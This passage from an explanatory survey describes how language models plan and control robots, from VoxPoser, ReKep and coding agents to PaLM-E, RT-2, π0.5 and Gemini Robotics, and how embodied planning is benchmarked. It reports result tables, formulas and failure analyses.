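The robot moves to the first point on the path, and the planner then computes a new path from the latest camera images, five times a second. GPT-4 does not have to write new code each time, because the same code can rebuild the map when the vase or the drawer moves. The loop that controls the arm can therefore run fast even though the language model is slow.

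Huang and colleagues tested five tasks on a real arm, with ten attempts at each. They compared VoxPoser with a version of Code as Policies that had only basic functions, such as moving to a position and closing the gripper.

| Task | Basic functions | VoxPoser | VoxPoser, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to one object while avoiding another | 0/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Set the table | 7/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 |
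| Close a drawer | 0/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| Open a bottle | 5/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Sweep up paper | 0/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| All tasks | 24% | 88% | 70% |

The disturbances included pushing the arm, moving the objects and pulling the drawer open again after the robot had closed it. The version of Code as Policies with basic functions never succeeded under disturbance. Unlike the original, it had no pick-and-place function, but VoxPoser had none either. Neither system was trained on the tasks. Most of VoxPoser's errors on the real arm came from perception. The detector was sensitive to how objects lay at the start and was less reliable at finding parts of objects.

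### ReKep's relations between points

A value map works well for getting the gripper to a place, but pouring tea depends on the relation between the teapot's spout and the cup. *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also from Li's group, describes tasks through such relations. Vision models mark and number candidate points on the objects in a camera image. GPT-4o, a multimodal model, receives the numbered image and the instruction, divides the task into stages, and writes a Python function for each relation that must hold. Each function returns zero or less when its relation holds.

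For example, a function for holding the spout ten centimetres above the cup could be:

f = |spout − (cup opening + 10 cm upwards)| − 1 cm

The final term allows an error of one centimetre. If the spout is at the right height but three centimetres to one side, *f* is two centimetres, so the relation does not hold yet. GPT-4o does not have to estimate the coordinates, because a tracker supplies them while the robot moves.

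For each stage, a numerical solver works out where the gripper should end up and then how it should get there:

- End of the stage: choose the gripper pose *e* that minimises λ_goal(*e*), subject to f(*k*) ≤ 0 for every condition on the end of the stage.
- Path: choose the poses e₁, e₂, … that minimise Σₜ λ_path(eₜ), subject to f(kₜ) ≤ 0 at every moment *t* for every condition on the path.

A pose is a position and an orientation, and *k* stands for the positions of the tracked points. The λ terms penalize things like collisions, poses the arm can't reach and, for the path, unnecessary length. One path condition is that the teapot stays upright while the robot carries it to the cup. In practice the solver enforces each condition with a large penalty for breaking it, so it can return a movement that slightly breaks one.

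The solver takes about a second to find the first solution, then updates it about ten times a second. It assumes that the points on a held object move rigidly with the gripper. If someone takes the teapot out of the gripper, the robot no longer meets the condition that it is holding the teapot, so it goes back to an earlier stage to grasp it again.

Huang and colleagues tried seven tasks on real robots, ten times each, including pouring tea, putting a book on a shelf, and using two arms to fold a sweater or pack shoes. They repeated three of the tasks while someone moved the objects.

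| Tests | VoxPoser | ReKep, automatic | ReKep, relations specified by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks | 10% | 44% | 69% |
| Three tasks with disturbances | 7% | 27% | 47% |

VoxPoser succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts on its own five tasks and 10 per cent in ReKep's tests, even with the newer model GPT-4o. The success rates of such systems therefore depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Better programming would solve only part of the problem, because ReKep's robot still failed in 31 per cent of attempts when people specified the relations.

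The team inspected the failures to find which component had caused them. The point tracker caused the most, because the arm or another object often hid the points. GPT-4o and the component that marks the points also caused a considerable share, for instance when GPT-4o chose the wrong point. The solver caused fewer. Such diagnosis is much easier when a system has separate parts that pass readable results to each other.

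ReKep did better than trained policies when the situation changed. In a simulated tea-pouring test with objects in familiar positions, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded 93 per cent of the time and ReKep 75 per cent. With unfamiliar objects, the trained policy's success rate fell to 14 per cent, while ReKep's was 72. On a much longer task, preparing a breakfast tray in ten stages, the automatic version could not find all the right points or write all the relations, and people had to supply them.

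### Missing functions and contact

A language model can write a missing calculation, such as the one that spaces the blocks, but it can't supply a sensor or movement the robot lacks. Liang and colleagues point out that no vision-language model of the time could describe whether a path was "bumpy", so a program had no way to check for that. They also expected the method to fail on instructions much more complex than the examples, such as building a house from blocks.

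Tasks that involve contact are harder still, because a detector can locate a door handle but can't show how stiff it is or which way the door will swing. For most tasks, VoxPoser's planner assumed that objects would stay still while the gripper moved. It succeeded in only 7 per cent of attempts to open a simulated door and 18 per cent of attempts to open a refrigerator. When the robot practised around the paths VoxPoser proposed, it learned a model of how the objects respond in under three minutes, and success rose to 88 and 92 per cent. Without those paths, learning exceeded a limit of 12 hours.

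ReKep's tests left out objects with hinges or sliding parts, because the team thought handling them required better spatial reasoning than the vision-language models of 2024 had. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from visual inputs, still treats the link between code and the physical world as the central bottleneck. Code consists of discrete symbols, whereas movement is continuous and partly random, and depends on the robot's shape and calibration.

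### Coding agents that revise their own programs

Liang and colleagues tried having a language model correct faulty programs in 2022, but the results were inconsistent and they left it out of their experiments. Language models have since become much better at programming. Coding agents, which write software, run it and fix what goes wrong, now do this with robot programs too.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), including Fei-Fei Li, tested in *CaP-X* how much of the success of such programs came from the model and how much from the functions people had given it. They ran 12 models, the latest from late 2025, on seven simulated tasks such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, with 100 attempts per task in each setting. Success fell steadily as they replaced ready-made functions with basic ones, such as one that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. The people who wrote the pick-and-place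 functions therefore deserve some of the credit for the 2022 results.

Seven of the paper's authors also wrote programs for the tasks, and these succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time. No model matched that rate when given the basic functions and one attempt at the program. The comparison favours the people, who could run and debug their code before the test.

The models did better when they could also revise their programs during a task. Printed output and error messages helped most models. Adding raw camera images gave worse results than text alone, possibly because models rarely train on code together with pictures of what a robot did. The best feedback came from a second model that described in words what had changed between two images. With this feedback, agents that had only basic functions could do as well as agents with ready-made ones. The tested models are about a year old, so the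 gap between them and the human programmers may have narrowed.

Agents can revise a robot's program during a task. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) describes an agent that inspects the scene, writes code for the next stretch of movement, runs it and repairs it in one session. If the robot drops an object, the agent can examine the new scene and change the grasp before trying again. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, a generated program can read the sensors and choose an action at every control step without calling the model again. The agent revises the program only after that stretch of movement ends.

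OpenETA, described in *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026), works in smaller steps. The model makes one call that moves the robot, receives a new observation and then decides on the next call. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 92 of 130 simulated tasks on the first attempt and 117 at least once in five attempts. The steps are easy to trace, but the robot has to wait for the model more often.

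The agent can also do all its revising in advance. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent develops a program by trying it on a real robot, and the team then freezes the program. The finished program uses cameras and control software but no language model. The agent developed programs for eight tasks, some of which need two arms, and a person could reset the scene at most ten times per task. The frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92 per cent. Average times per task ranged from about one minute to just over two.

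The team also compared ways of helping the agent on the task of plugging in a charger. Each program ran 30 times on the real robot.

| Help available to the agent | Success | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 hours |
| Advice and videos of a person's hands, on request | 73% | 3.8 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, on request | 87% | 3.7 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 53% | 7.2 hours |
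| Robot demonstrations at the start, then practice only in a simulator | 0% | 3.5 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations on request, with a simulator when useful | 100% | 2.6 hours |

For the robot demonstrations, a person moved the arms through the task by hand, so the agent received the actual arm positions. The program developed in the simulator could not grasp the plug, so it failed before it reached the socket. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind spots at close range. The team developed only one program in each condition, so another run could change the ranking. Still, the failure after simulator practice fits the older evidence on the gap between simulators and real rooms.

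Other results on similar tasks are weaker. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that programs written by agents that received feedback after each skill hung a tool in 90 per cent of attempts, but inserted a USB-C plug in only 20 per cent and routed a cable in 27 per cent. One possible remedy is for the program to respond to measured force as well as position. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Fable that writes such programs for contact-heavy tasks.

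Some systems also keep the programs that work. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes RAX, in which a coding agent practises a new skill on the robot and adds it to a library only after testing it. The agent also writes checks for whether the skill can start and whether it has finished. Unlike SayCan, such an agent can add to its own list of skills.

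## PaLM-E, RT-2 and Gemini Robotics, models that see, plan and act

SayCan's language model received no camera image, and the programs Codex wrote got object positions from a detector. These planners could use only the parts of the scene that other software had turned into words or numbers. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) removed this limit by training PaLM, the language model in SayCan, to take images and other sensor data alongside text. A few months later, Google's RT-2 also produced the arm's movements, so one network served as both planner and policy. Later systems from Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence brought back the separate planning step, but used images for both planning and control.

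### How an image enters the prompt

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector and does all its further computing on the vectors. The rest of the network therefore works the same way whether a vector came from a word or from something else. Driess and colleagues added an encoder, a network that turns an image into a series of vectors of the same length as the word vectors. They placed these where the image belongs in the sentence:

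- xᵢ = γ(wᵢ) if position *i* in the prompt holds a text token wᵢ
- xᵢ = φ(O)ᵢ if position *i* holds part of an observation O

Here γ is the language model's table of word vectors and φ is the encoder. If a person asks what happened between two photographs, the first photograph's vectors come right after the word "between" and the second's come after "and".

The observation can also be a list of numbers, such as the position, size and colour of each object, which a small network converts into vectors. Another encoder produces a separate set of vectors for each object in the scene. The prompt can then label the objects as object 1, object 2 and so on, so that a plan can refer to one of several blocks of the same colour.

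PaLM-E outputs text, so it still needs separate skills to move the robot. In the kitchen tests, the prompt contained the person's instruction, the steps taken so far and the current camera image. The model wrote the next step, a separate policy carried it out, and a new image went into the next prompt. Unlike SayCan, which chose from a fixed list of skills, PaLM-E had to learn from its training and the prompt which skills the robot had.

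A policy called RT-1 (Robotics Transformer 1), which Google had introduced in 2022, moved the arm. It is a network that takes camera images and a short instruction and outputs arm commands. With 35 million parameters, it was far smaller than the largest PaLM-E, which had 562 billion. In another test, an arm pushed blocks around a table while PaLM-E wrote a new subgoal once a second and a small policy issued movements five times a second. In earlier work with the same small policy, a person had supplied the subgoals.

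### What training on many tasks added

Robot data made up only 8.9 per cent of PaLM-E's full training mixture, and most of the rest was images and text from the internet. To measure what the mixture contributed, Driess and colleagues used a simulated table on which a robot had to grasp and stack objects. Many sequences of steps fail in this setting because an early move can block a later one. They gave the model only 320 examples for each of two planning tasks.

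| Planner | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, with perfect affordances | 38.7% | 33.3% |
| PaLM-E, trained on this robot's data only | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| PaLM-E, trained on the full mixture | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| PaLM-E, with a separate 3D encoding of each object | 82.5% | 76.2% |

The full mixture more than doubled the success rate, although it contained no additional examples of these tasks. SayCan did badly even with perfect affordances, because an affordance shows only whether an action is possible now, not whether it will make a later step impossible. The best version in the table used no large web data set, but its encoder had learned to separate a scene into objects in three dimensions. Web data and a better description of the scene were therefore two ways to make up for scarce robot data.

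PaLM-E also judged whether a skill would work and whether it had worked, two jobs that had needed separate networks in SayCan and Inner Monologue. It answered both questions as text, with an image in the prompt. Driess and colleagues scored the answers with F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a model finds every case and raises no false alarms. For predicting whether a skill was possible, PaLM-E scored 0.78 when trained on one robot and 0.87 when trained on the full mixture, against 0.63 for value functions from reinforcement learning. For detecting whether a skill had failed, it scored 0.91 in both cases, against 0.89 for a purpose-built detector.

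The evidence from the real kitchen is weaker. Driess and colleagues trained the planner on 2,912 sequences from SayCan's runs and saw the robot carry out long tasks even when people interfered, but they did not measure a success rate. Training on images also made the smaller models worse at writing. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 87 per cent lower on language-generation tests, compared with 4 per cent lower for the largest.

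### How RT-2 turns a movement into tokens

PaLM-E passed only short commands to RT-1, the policy beneath it. If a person asked for the can to go next to a picture of a singer, PaLM-E might recognise the singer, but RT-1 could not, and it had learned only a small set of instructions. Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that Google's robots did not have enough onboard computing power for a model of PaLM-E's size, so PaLM-E ran in the cloud and RT-1 ran on the robot.

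Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, dropped the small policy and trained existing vision-language models to output the arm's movements directly. They introduced the term vision-language-action model. Their base models were PaLI-X, in versions with 5 and 55 billion parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E.

A movement consists of continuous quantities and a language model outputs tokens, so the team had to convert one into the other. They used RT-1's method, which describes each action with eight numbers:

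- one for ending the attempt
- three for the change in the hand's position
- three for the change in its rotation
- one for how far the gripper is open

They divided the range of each quantity, except the first, into 256 equal bins and replaced the exact value with the number of its bin. If the bins run from 0 to 255, the middle of bin *k* is:

value = low + (k + ½) · (high − low) / 256

In one example in the paper, a hungry person makes a request and the robot picks up a chocolate bar, with 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255 as one action. To turn the bins back into a movement, we can assume that one action moves the hand by up to 5 centimetres and rotates it by up to 15 degrees in either direction. These ranges are invented.

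| Token | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | end of the attempt | presumably "carry on", since the paper's examples all start with 1 |
| 128 | movement along x | +0.2 mm |
| 124 | movement along y | −1.4 mm |
| 136 | movement along z | +3.3 mm |
| 121 | rotation about x | −0.8° |
| 158 | rotation about y | +3.6° |
| 111 | rotation about z | −1.9° |
| 255 | gripper | one end of its range |

The hand moves a few millimetres and turns slightly. The robot then takes a new image and the model outputs eight more numbers, and this repeats until the task ends. In the paper, the numbers are changes from the hand's current position, not target coordinates as Lee describes them. Rounding to the middle of a bin creates an error of at most half a bin, or 0.2 millimetres with these ranges, which is a small problem compared with finding the object.

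Neither model needed new tokens added to its vocabulary. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, and for PaLM-E the team gave new meanings to the 256 least-used tokens. They could then format robot data like questions about pictures. For example, the input is a camera image and a question asking what the robot should do to pick up the can, and the correct answer is the string of eight numbers.

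The robot data came from 13 robots that people operated in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues trained the models on this data and the original web data together, with robot examples making up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E. Models trained only on robot data at this stage performed worse in unfamiliar scenes, probably because they lost some of what they had learned from the web. When RT-2 controls a robot, the software restricts its output to valid action tokens.

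### RT-2 compared with RT-1

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, which was trained on the same robot data but not first on images and text from the web. In the table, the "hard" tests use objects that are harder to grasp or scenes that look less like the training kitchen.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, from PaLI-X (55B) | RT-2, from PaLM-E (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
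| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects, easy | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar objects, hard | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| Unfamiliar backgrounds, easy | 71% | 96% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar backgrounds, hard | 9% | 48% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar surroundings, easy | 26% | 63% | 36% |
| Unfamiliar surroundings, hard | 14% | 35% | 33% |
| Average of the unfamiliar tests | 32% | 62% | 62% |

Web training made no difference on familiar tasks but nearly doubled RT-2's success on unfamiliar ones. RT-2 was also hundreds of times larger than RT-1, but size alone did not produce the gain. When the team trained the 5-billion-parameter network from scratch on robot data, it did very poorly.

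A second set of tests used instructions that depended on knowledge missing from the robot data. Some involved symbols, such as moving an apple to the number 3. Others required reasoning, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one, or following an instruction in Spanish. The rest involved recognising people. On average, RT-1 succeeded in 17 per cent of these trials, RT-2 with PaLM-E in 40 per cent and RT-2 with PaLI-X in 60 per cent.

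The best-known example is the instruction to move a coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph lay on the counter beside those of Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg. Karol Hausman, a member of the team, told an interviewer that this was when it "clicked" for them, according to Lee. The team tested three instructions about celebrities five times each. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded in 8 of the 15 trials (53 per cent) and the PaLM-E version in 5 (33 per cent). A robot that moved the can to one of the three photographs at random would succeed about a third of the time.

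RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data. It could put a can next to a singer's photograph because it had already learned to move cans next to things. Brohan and colleagues report that it performed poorly at grasping an object by its handle, wiping with a towel, folding, and reasoning through several steps. It also had trouble predicting how unfamiliar objects would respond to a push, and in one test the arm reached the right pen but then pushed it off the table.

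Speed was the other main problem. The 55-billion-parameter version ran in a data centre and could choose only one to three actions a second, and the 5-billion version about five. At three actions a second, a slipping cup can fall half a metre before the model gets a new image.

The team also trained a version for a few hundred more steps so that it would write a short plan before each action. It picked a rock when asked for something to use as a hammer, and an energy drink for a tired person. Brohan and colleagues showed examples like these but did not measure how often the method worked. Still, the result suggested a compromise in which one network produces both a step in words and the movement that carries it out.

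### π0.5 and the written subtask

Hausman was among five roboticists who left Google to found Physical Intelligence. In April 2025 the company described π0.5 ("pi oh five"), a VLA that controls wheeled robots with two arms. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had the same model do both jobs in turn. Given "clean the bedroom" and the camera images, it first writes a subtask such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces the movement for that subtask:

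π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

- *o* is the observation, meaning the camera images and the robot's joint positions.
- ℓ is the person's instruction.
- ℓ̂ is the subtask that the model writes.
- *a* is a run of movement that follows.

In the first factor on the right, the movement depends on the subtask and the images but not on the original instruction. The model writes subtasks less often than it produces movements.

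RT-2's method of writing one token for each number would be too slow for a π0.5 robot, which has 18 or 19 joints and other moving parts to control and receives targets for them 50 times a second. The model would have to write at least 900 tokens a second. Black and colleagues used compressed action tokens in the first stage of training, because large models learn quickly from tokens. In the second stage they added a smaller set of weights, the action expert, which produces a whole run of continuous movement at once.

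The action expert uses a technique called flow matching. In training, the software mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise ω:

a_τ = τ · a + (1 − τ) · ω

The number τ runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for the recorded movement. The network learns to predict the difference ω − a from the mixture. When the robot is working, the software starts from noise and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference in each of ten steps. If the noise for one joint were 0.8 and the right value 0.3, a perfect network would predict 0.5 every time, and ten steps of 0.05 would bring the value down to 0.3.

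Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in about 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from fixed robot arms, laboratory robots, and web images with captions or questions. People also labelled the subtasks in the robot recordings. Experts guided a robot through chores by telling it each step, and the model learned to write those steps itself.

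The team tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data, with tasks such as putting dishes in the sink or clothes in a laundry basket. Most tasks took two to five minutes, and the longest behaviours the team showed lasted 10 to 15. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50 per cent. In mock homes, a model trained on recordings from 104 locations did about as well as one that had also trained in the test homes. Models trained only on wheeled-robot recordings, without the other data sources, did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes.

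Black and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing the subtasks:

1. The full model, which writes its own subtasks, did best, and slightly surprisingly it beat a human expert who chose each subtask for the robot.
2. A model that trained on subtasks but went straight from the instruction to the movement came second.
3. A model that never trained on subtasks did much worse.
4. GPT-4, which chose from a list of common subtasks without any training on robot data, did worst of all.

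Most of the benefit therefore came from learning about subtasks, and writing them out during the task added less. GPT-4's result shows that general knowledge of housework was not enough. A planner also has to choose steps that its policy can carry out, based on what the robot's cameras show. GPT-4 was already old in 2025, so we can infer little from its result about how much robot training a newer model would need.

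The planning step also caused errors. Sometimes the robot opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. The model had little memory of earlier images, which made it harder to work across rooms or keep track of where things were. According to Hu and colleagues, its successor π0.7 (2026) can take subtasks from a higher-level policy, a human coach or a model that predicts future images, and a subtask can include a picture of the intended result as well as words.

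### Gemini Robotics-ER above a VLA

Google DeepMind divided the work between two models, which *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) introduced in March 2025. Both are built on the multimodal model Gemini 2.0. Gemini Robotics is a VLA. Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning") is a vision-language model with extra training on questions that come up in robot tasks, such as where to grasp an object and whether a task is finished.

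Roboticists often call the reasoning model System 2 and the fast policy under it System 1. The names come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic judgement and System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning.

The next version followed in the autumn of 2025. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), the reasoning model acts as an orchestrator. It receives the person's request and the camera images, breaks the task into steps, and uses the VLA as one of its tools. It also checks that each step is finished before starting the next. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, it might look up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, decide that a rain jacket is needed, and tell the VLA to pack it. The VLA then divides this instruction into movements lasting a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket out of the wardrobe.

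The VLA can also write text before it acts, which the team calls thinking. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The VLA next wrote an instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand. So the lower level also does some planning, and the VLA did better on multi-step tasks with thinking turned on.

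To find out what the orchestrator added, the team ran eight long tasks on two types of two-armed robot. Some required a web search, for example to find the local rules for sorting rubbish. Others required the robot to remember how a desk had looked and restore it, or to follow nine steps to put blocks in a drawer. The team scored progress, so unfinished tasks could earn partial credit. The VLA alone, with its written thinking switched on, scored at most 44 per cent on any task, while the VLA and orchestrator together often scored close to 80 per cent.

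This is good evidence that the system needs a stronger planner on long tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using two models instead of one, because the VLA was smaller, specialised for movement and had no web search. A single large model with the same tools might do better, if it could run fast enough.

The team also replaced the reasoning model with an ordinary Gemini model of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded why subtasks failed:

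| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash plans | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction to the VLA | 25.5% | 9% |
| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to carry out the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| All causes | 44.5% | 22% |

Training the planner for robots removed about two-thirds of the planning errors. The VLA's failures also fell, even though the VLA was the same. Better instructions may have made its task easier, although the difference could be partly chance. With the better planner, planning and movement caused the same number of failures, so improving only one would have removed less than half of the remaining failures.

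### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind released the next generation on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models: a VLA, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot, and the reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2. The earlier VLAs moved a humanoid only from the waist up. The new one controls the whole body, including the legs, and a five-fingered hand with 22 joints. In one demonstration, a humanoid walked to a table, picked up a watering can, took a few steps and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Parada writes that the robots still need to move faster. The smaller VLA can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples.

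The results depend heavily on the robot's hand. *Gemini Robotics 2*, an analysis of DeepMind's published figures by the software company eesel AI, reports that a robot with a two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion in 89.6 per cent of attempts, while the five-fingered hand sealed a ziplock bag in only 40 per cent. The five-fingered hand's average success rate over its five tasks was in the mid-forties. DeepMind writes that manipulation with several fingers "remains challenging". Kanishka Rao, an engineer at DeepMind, explains the difficulty in Rogers (2026), *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, by saying that a robot needs to understand only its own body to do a backflip but has to understand the world to cook an egg.

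Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) records that ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and takes video and sound as well as images and text. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that the model can work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to stop. It can command any VLA, or other software such as a navigation program. In one demonstration it directed Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. It can also coordinate two robots of different types on one task.

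Most of the figures Hansen and Xu report measure how well ER 2 tracks progress on a task. In one test, the model had to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20 per cent complete to 80–100. It was right 57.4 per cent of the time, better than competing models and well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In another test, it had to find the moment at which something happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was accurate in 91.3 per cent of cases, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of a second hardly matters when a robot is putting a cup on a shelf, but it can make the robot overfill a cup when pouring coffee.

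Hansen and Xu also compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, in three set-ups: commanding a real VLA, commanding a simulated one, and giving instructions to a person who moved the robot by remote control. ER 2 did better in all three. The third set-up is useful because a skilled operator seldom fails at a simple movement, so most of the errors come from the planner.

The newest model in the family is Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA that Google DeepMind released on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds that it is also meant to learn faster. The new VLA replaces the lower of the two models, where an improvement would matter most for tasks like the ziplock bag, in which the plan is simple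 but the movement is hard.

### One model or two

Speed is the strongest argument for using two models. A robot arm needs new targets many times a second, and the largest RT-2 could choose at most three. A large planner can take a second or more for each decision if a small policy keeps the arm moving. π0.5 divides the work without using two separate models. Planning and movement share one network, but it writes subtasks less often than it generates movements, and a small group of weights handles the fast part. The planner also has to keep up with events. When the Gemini Robotics Team tested models on judging success live, five times a second, slow ones often answered after the scene had changed.

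Using two levels also allows each model to be trained on different data. A planner can learn from web pages, labelled video and spoken instructions, none of which record forces or joint angles, while the policy learns from robot recordings. Either model can be improved or replaced without retraining the other, as ER 2's ability to command any VLA shows. But a single model can also learn from both kinds of data, as RT-2 and π0.5 did, and then use web knowledge directly when choosing movements. With two models, the policy needs its own web knowledge, or it can't find the singer's photograph when the planner names her. Gemini Robotics therefore uses a VLA at the lower level instead of a small policy like RT-1.

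A written plan is easier to inspect than a stream of joint angles. An engineer who sees the wrong cup named in a plan can correct the prompt, whereas a wrong movement from RT-2 gives little sign of its cause. A planner can also refuse a dangerous step before the arm moves. Google DeepMind tests ER 2 on this and on whether it stops the robot when a person comes close. Google DeepMind (2026) recommends pairing its on-device VLA with a reasoning model for safety. A single model can also write out its plan, as π0.5 and the RT-2 variant do, but its movement isn't guaranteed to match the text. The match should be closer than usual in π0.5, because the instruction affects the movement only through the written subtask.

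The same bottleneck is the main weakness of the division, because the policy never receives anything the planner leaves out of its short command. If a person asks π0.5 to put the dishes in the sink and adds that the blue bowl is fragile, its movements can reflect the warning only if the subtask mentions it. The handover also creates a new kind of error, because someone or something has to decide when each step is finished. In the test with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, subtasks that ended at the wrong time made up 4 of the 22 points of failure. Subgoal pictures, which π0.7 accepts, can carry more information than a sentence. *Spotter* (2026) reverses the usual roles, so that the embodied model leads and a vision-language model reflects on its behalf.

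The planner and the policy that carries out its subtasks also have to suit each other. π0.5 did better with subtasks it had learned to write than with those chosen by a human expert, who surely knew more about housework. This is probably because the model's own subtasks matched what its policy could do. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed as planners in a similar way in 2025. Researchers have since tried using a far stronger general model, GPT-6 Astra, to supervise π0.5.

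## Tests of language models as planners

A robot's success rate depends on both the quality of its plans and the reliability of its arm. SayCan planned 84 per cent of its instructions correctly in the mock kitchen but carried out only 74 per cent. To test plans separately, researchers describe a scene to a language model in text, list the permitted actions, and run its plan in a simulator where a permitted action never slips or misses, so any failure comes from the plan.

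### Planning in four parts

In *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a team that included Fei-Fei Li tested 18 language models this way on household tasks from the BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome simulators. The models received no images, only a list of objects with their states and relations. Each test gave the model one of four jobs and left the rest to software or to answers that people had prepared:

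- In goal interpretation, the model turns an instruction into formal conditions. "Clean the refrigerator" becomes a condition that the refrigerator is not stained. The score is F1 against conditions that people wrote.
- In subgoal decomposition, the model lists the states on the way to the goal. The cloth is soaked, the agent holds it, the agent is next to the refrigerator, and the refrigerator is clean. A search program then looks for actions that lead from each state to the next.
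- In action sequencing, the model writes the actions themselves and the simulator runs them.
- In transition modelling, the model writes the preconditions and effects of each action, as Shakey's programmers once did by hand. One score compares these rules with an expert's. Another records whether a classical planner can reach the goal by using them.

Li and colleagues wrote the goals in linear temporal logic, which can express order as well as facts. To browse the internet, for example, the agent has to be on the chair, then hold the mouse in one hand and the keyboard in the other, then face the computer. Any plan that satisfies the formula passes, which is important in BEHAVIOR because its tasks have about 4,000 acceptable end states on average.

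### What counts as an error

Before each action runs, a program checks whether the object allows the action, whether the intended effect already holds, and whether the preconditions hold. When a precondition fails, the program records a missing step if the precondition has never held, or steps in the wrong order if it held earlier.

For example, one plan told the agent to put an onion on the worktop while the onion was in a closed container. No earlier step had opened the container, so this was a missing step. In another plan, the agent put down the soap and then tried to clean a cabinet. It had been holding the soap earlier, so this was an error of order. The table gives an example of each main type of error.

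| Error | Example | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Put the onion on the worktop | The onion's container is still closed |
| Wrong order | Put down the soap, then clean the cabinet | Cleaning requires the soap in hand |
| Additional step | Open the carton | It is already open |
| Impossible action | Pick up the refrigerator | It is too big to hold |
| Invented object | Use "countertop.84" | The scene has no such object |
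| Invented action | Pour the coffee | Pouring is not among the permitted actions |
| Wrong number of objects | Grab two things with one command | The command takes one object |
| False precondition | Lying down requires something to sit on | It requires something to lie on |
| False effect | Scrubbing an object leaves the brush clean | The object becomes clean |
| False goal | After a drink, the freezer is open | That is only a step on the way |
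| Missing goal | The chicken is on the table | It should be on a plate, and the plate on the table |

All the models made the mistake of putting the chicken on the table without a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and don't mention the plate because it is obvious, so text is a poor guide to this kind of fact. In other plans, later steps undid earlier ones. One plan put the first of three boards next to the second, then moved the second away to join the third.

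### The scores of 2024

The overall score is an average of the four jobs:

average = ¼ × [goal F1 + subgoal success + action success + ½ × (rule F1 + planner success)]

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, scored ¼ × [82.7 + 39.0 + 60.0 + ½ × (67.9 + 82.0)] = 64.2 on BEHAVIOR. A complete agent would have to do every job correctly in turn to finish a task, so this average is not the share of tasks it would finish.

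| Model | BEHAVIOR tasks completed in action sequencing | Plans with a missing step | BEHAVIOR average | VirtualHome average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81% | 6% | 74.9 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 25% | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 36% | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 39% | 48.8 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 38% | 48.1 | 47.3 |

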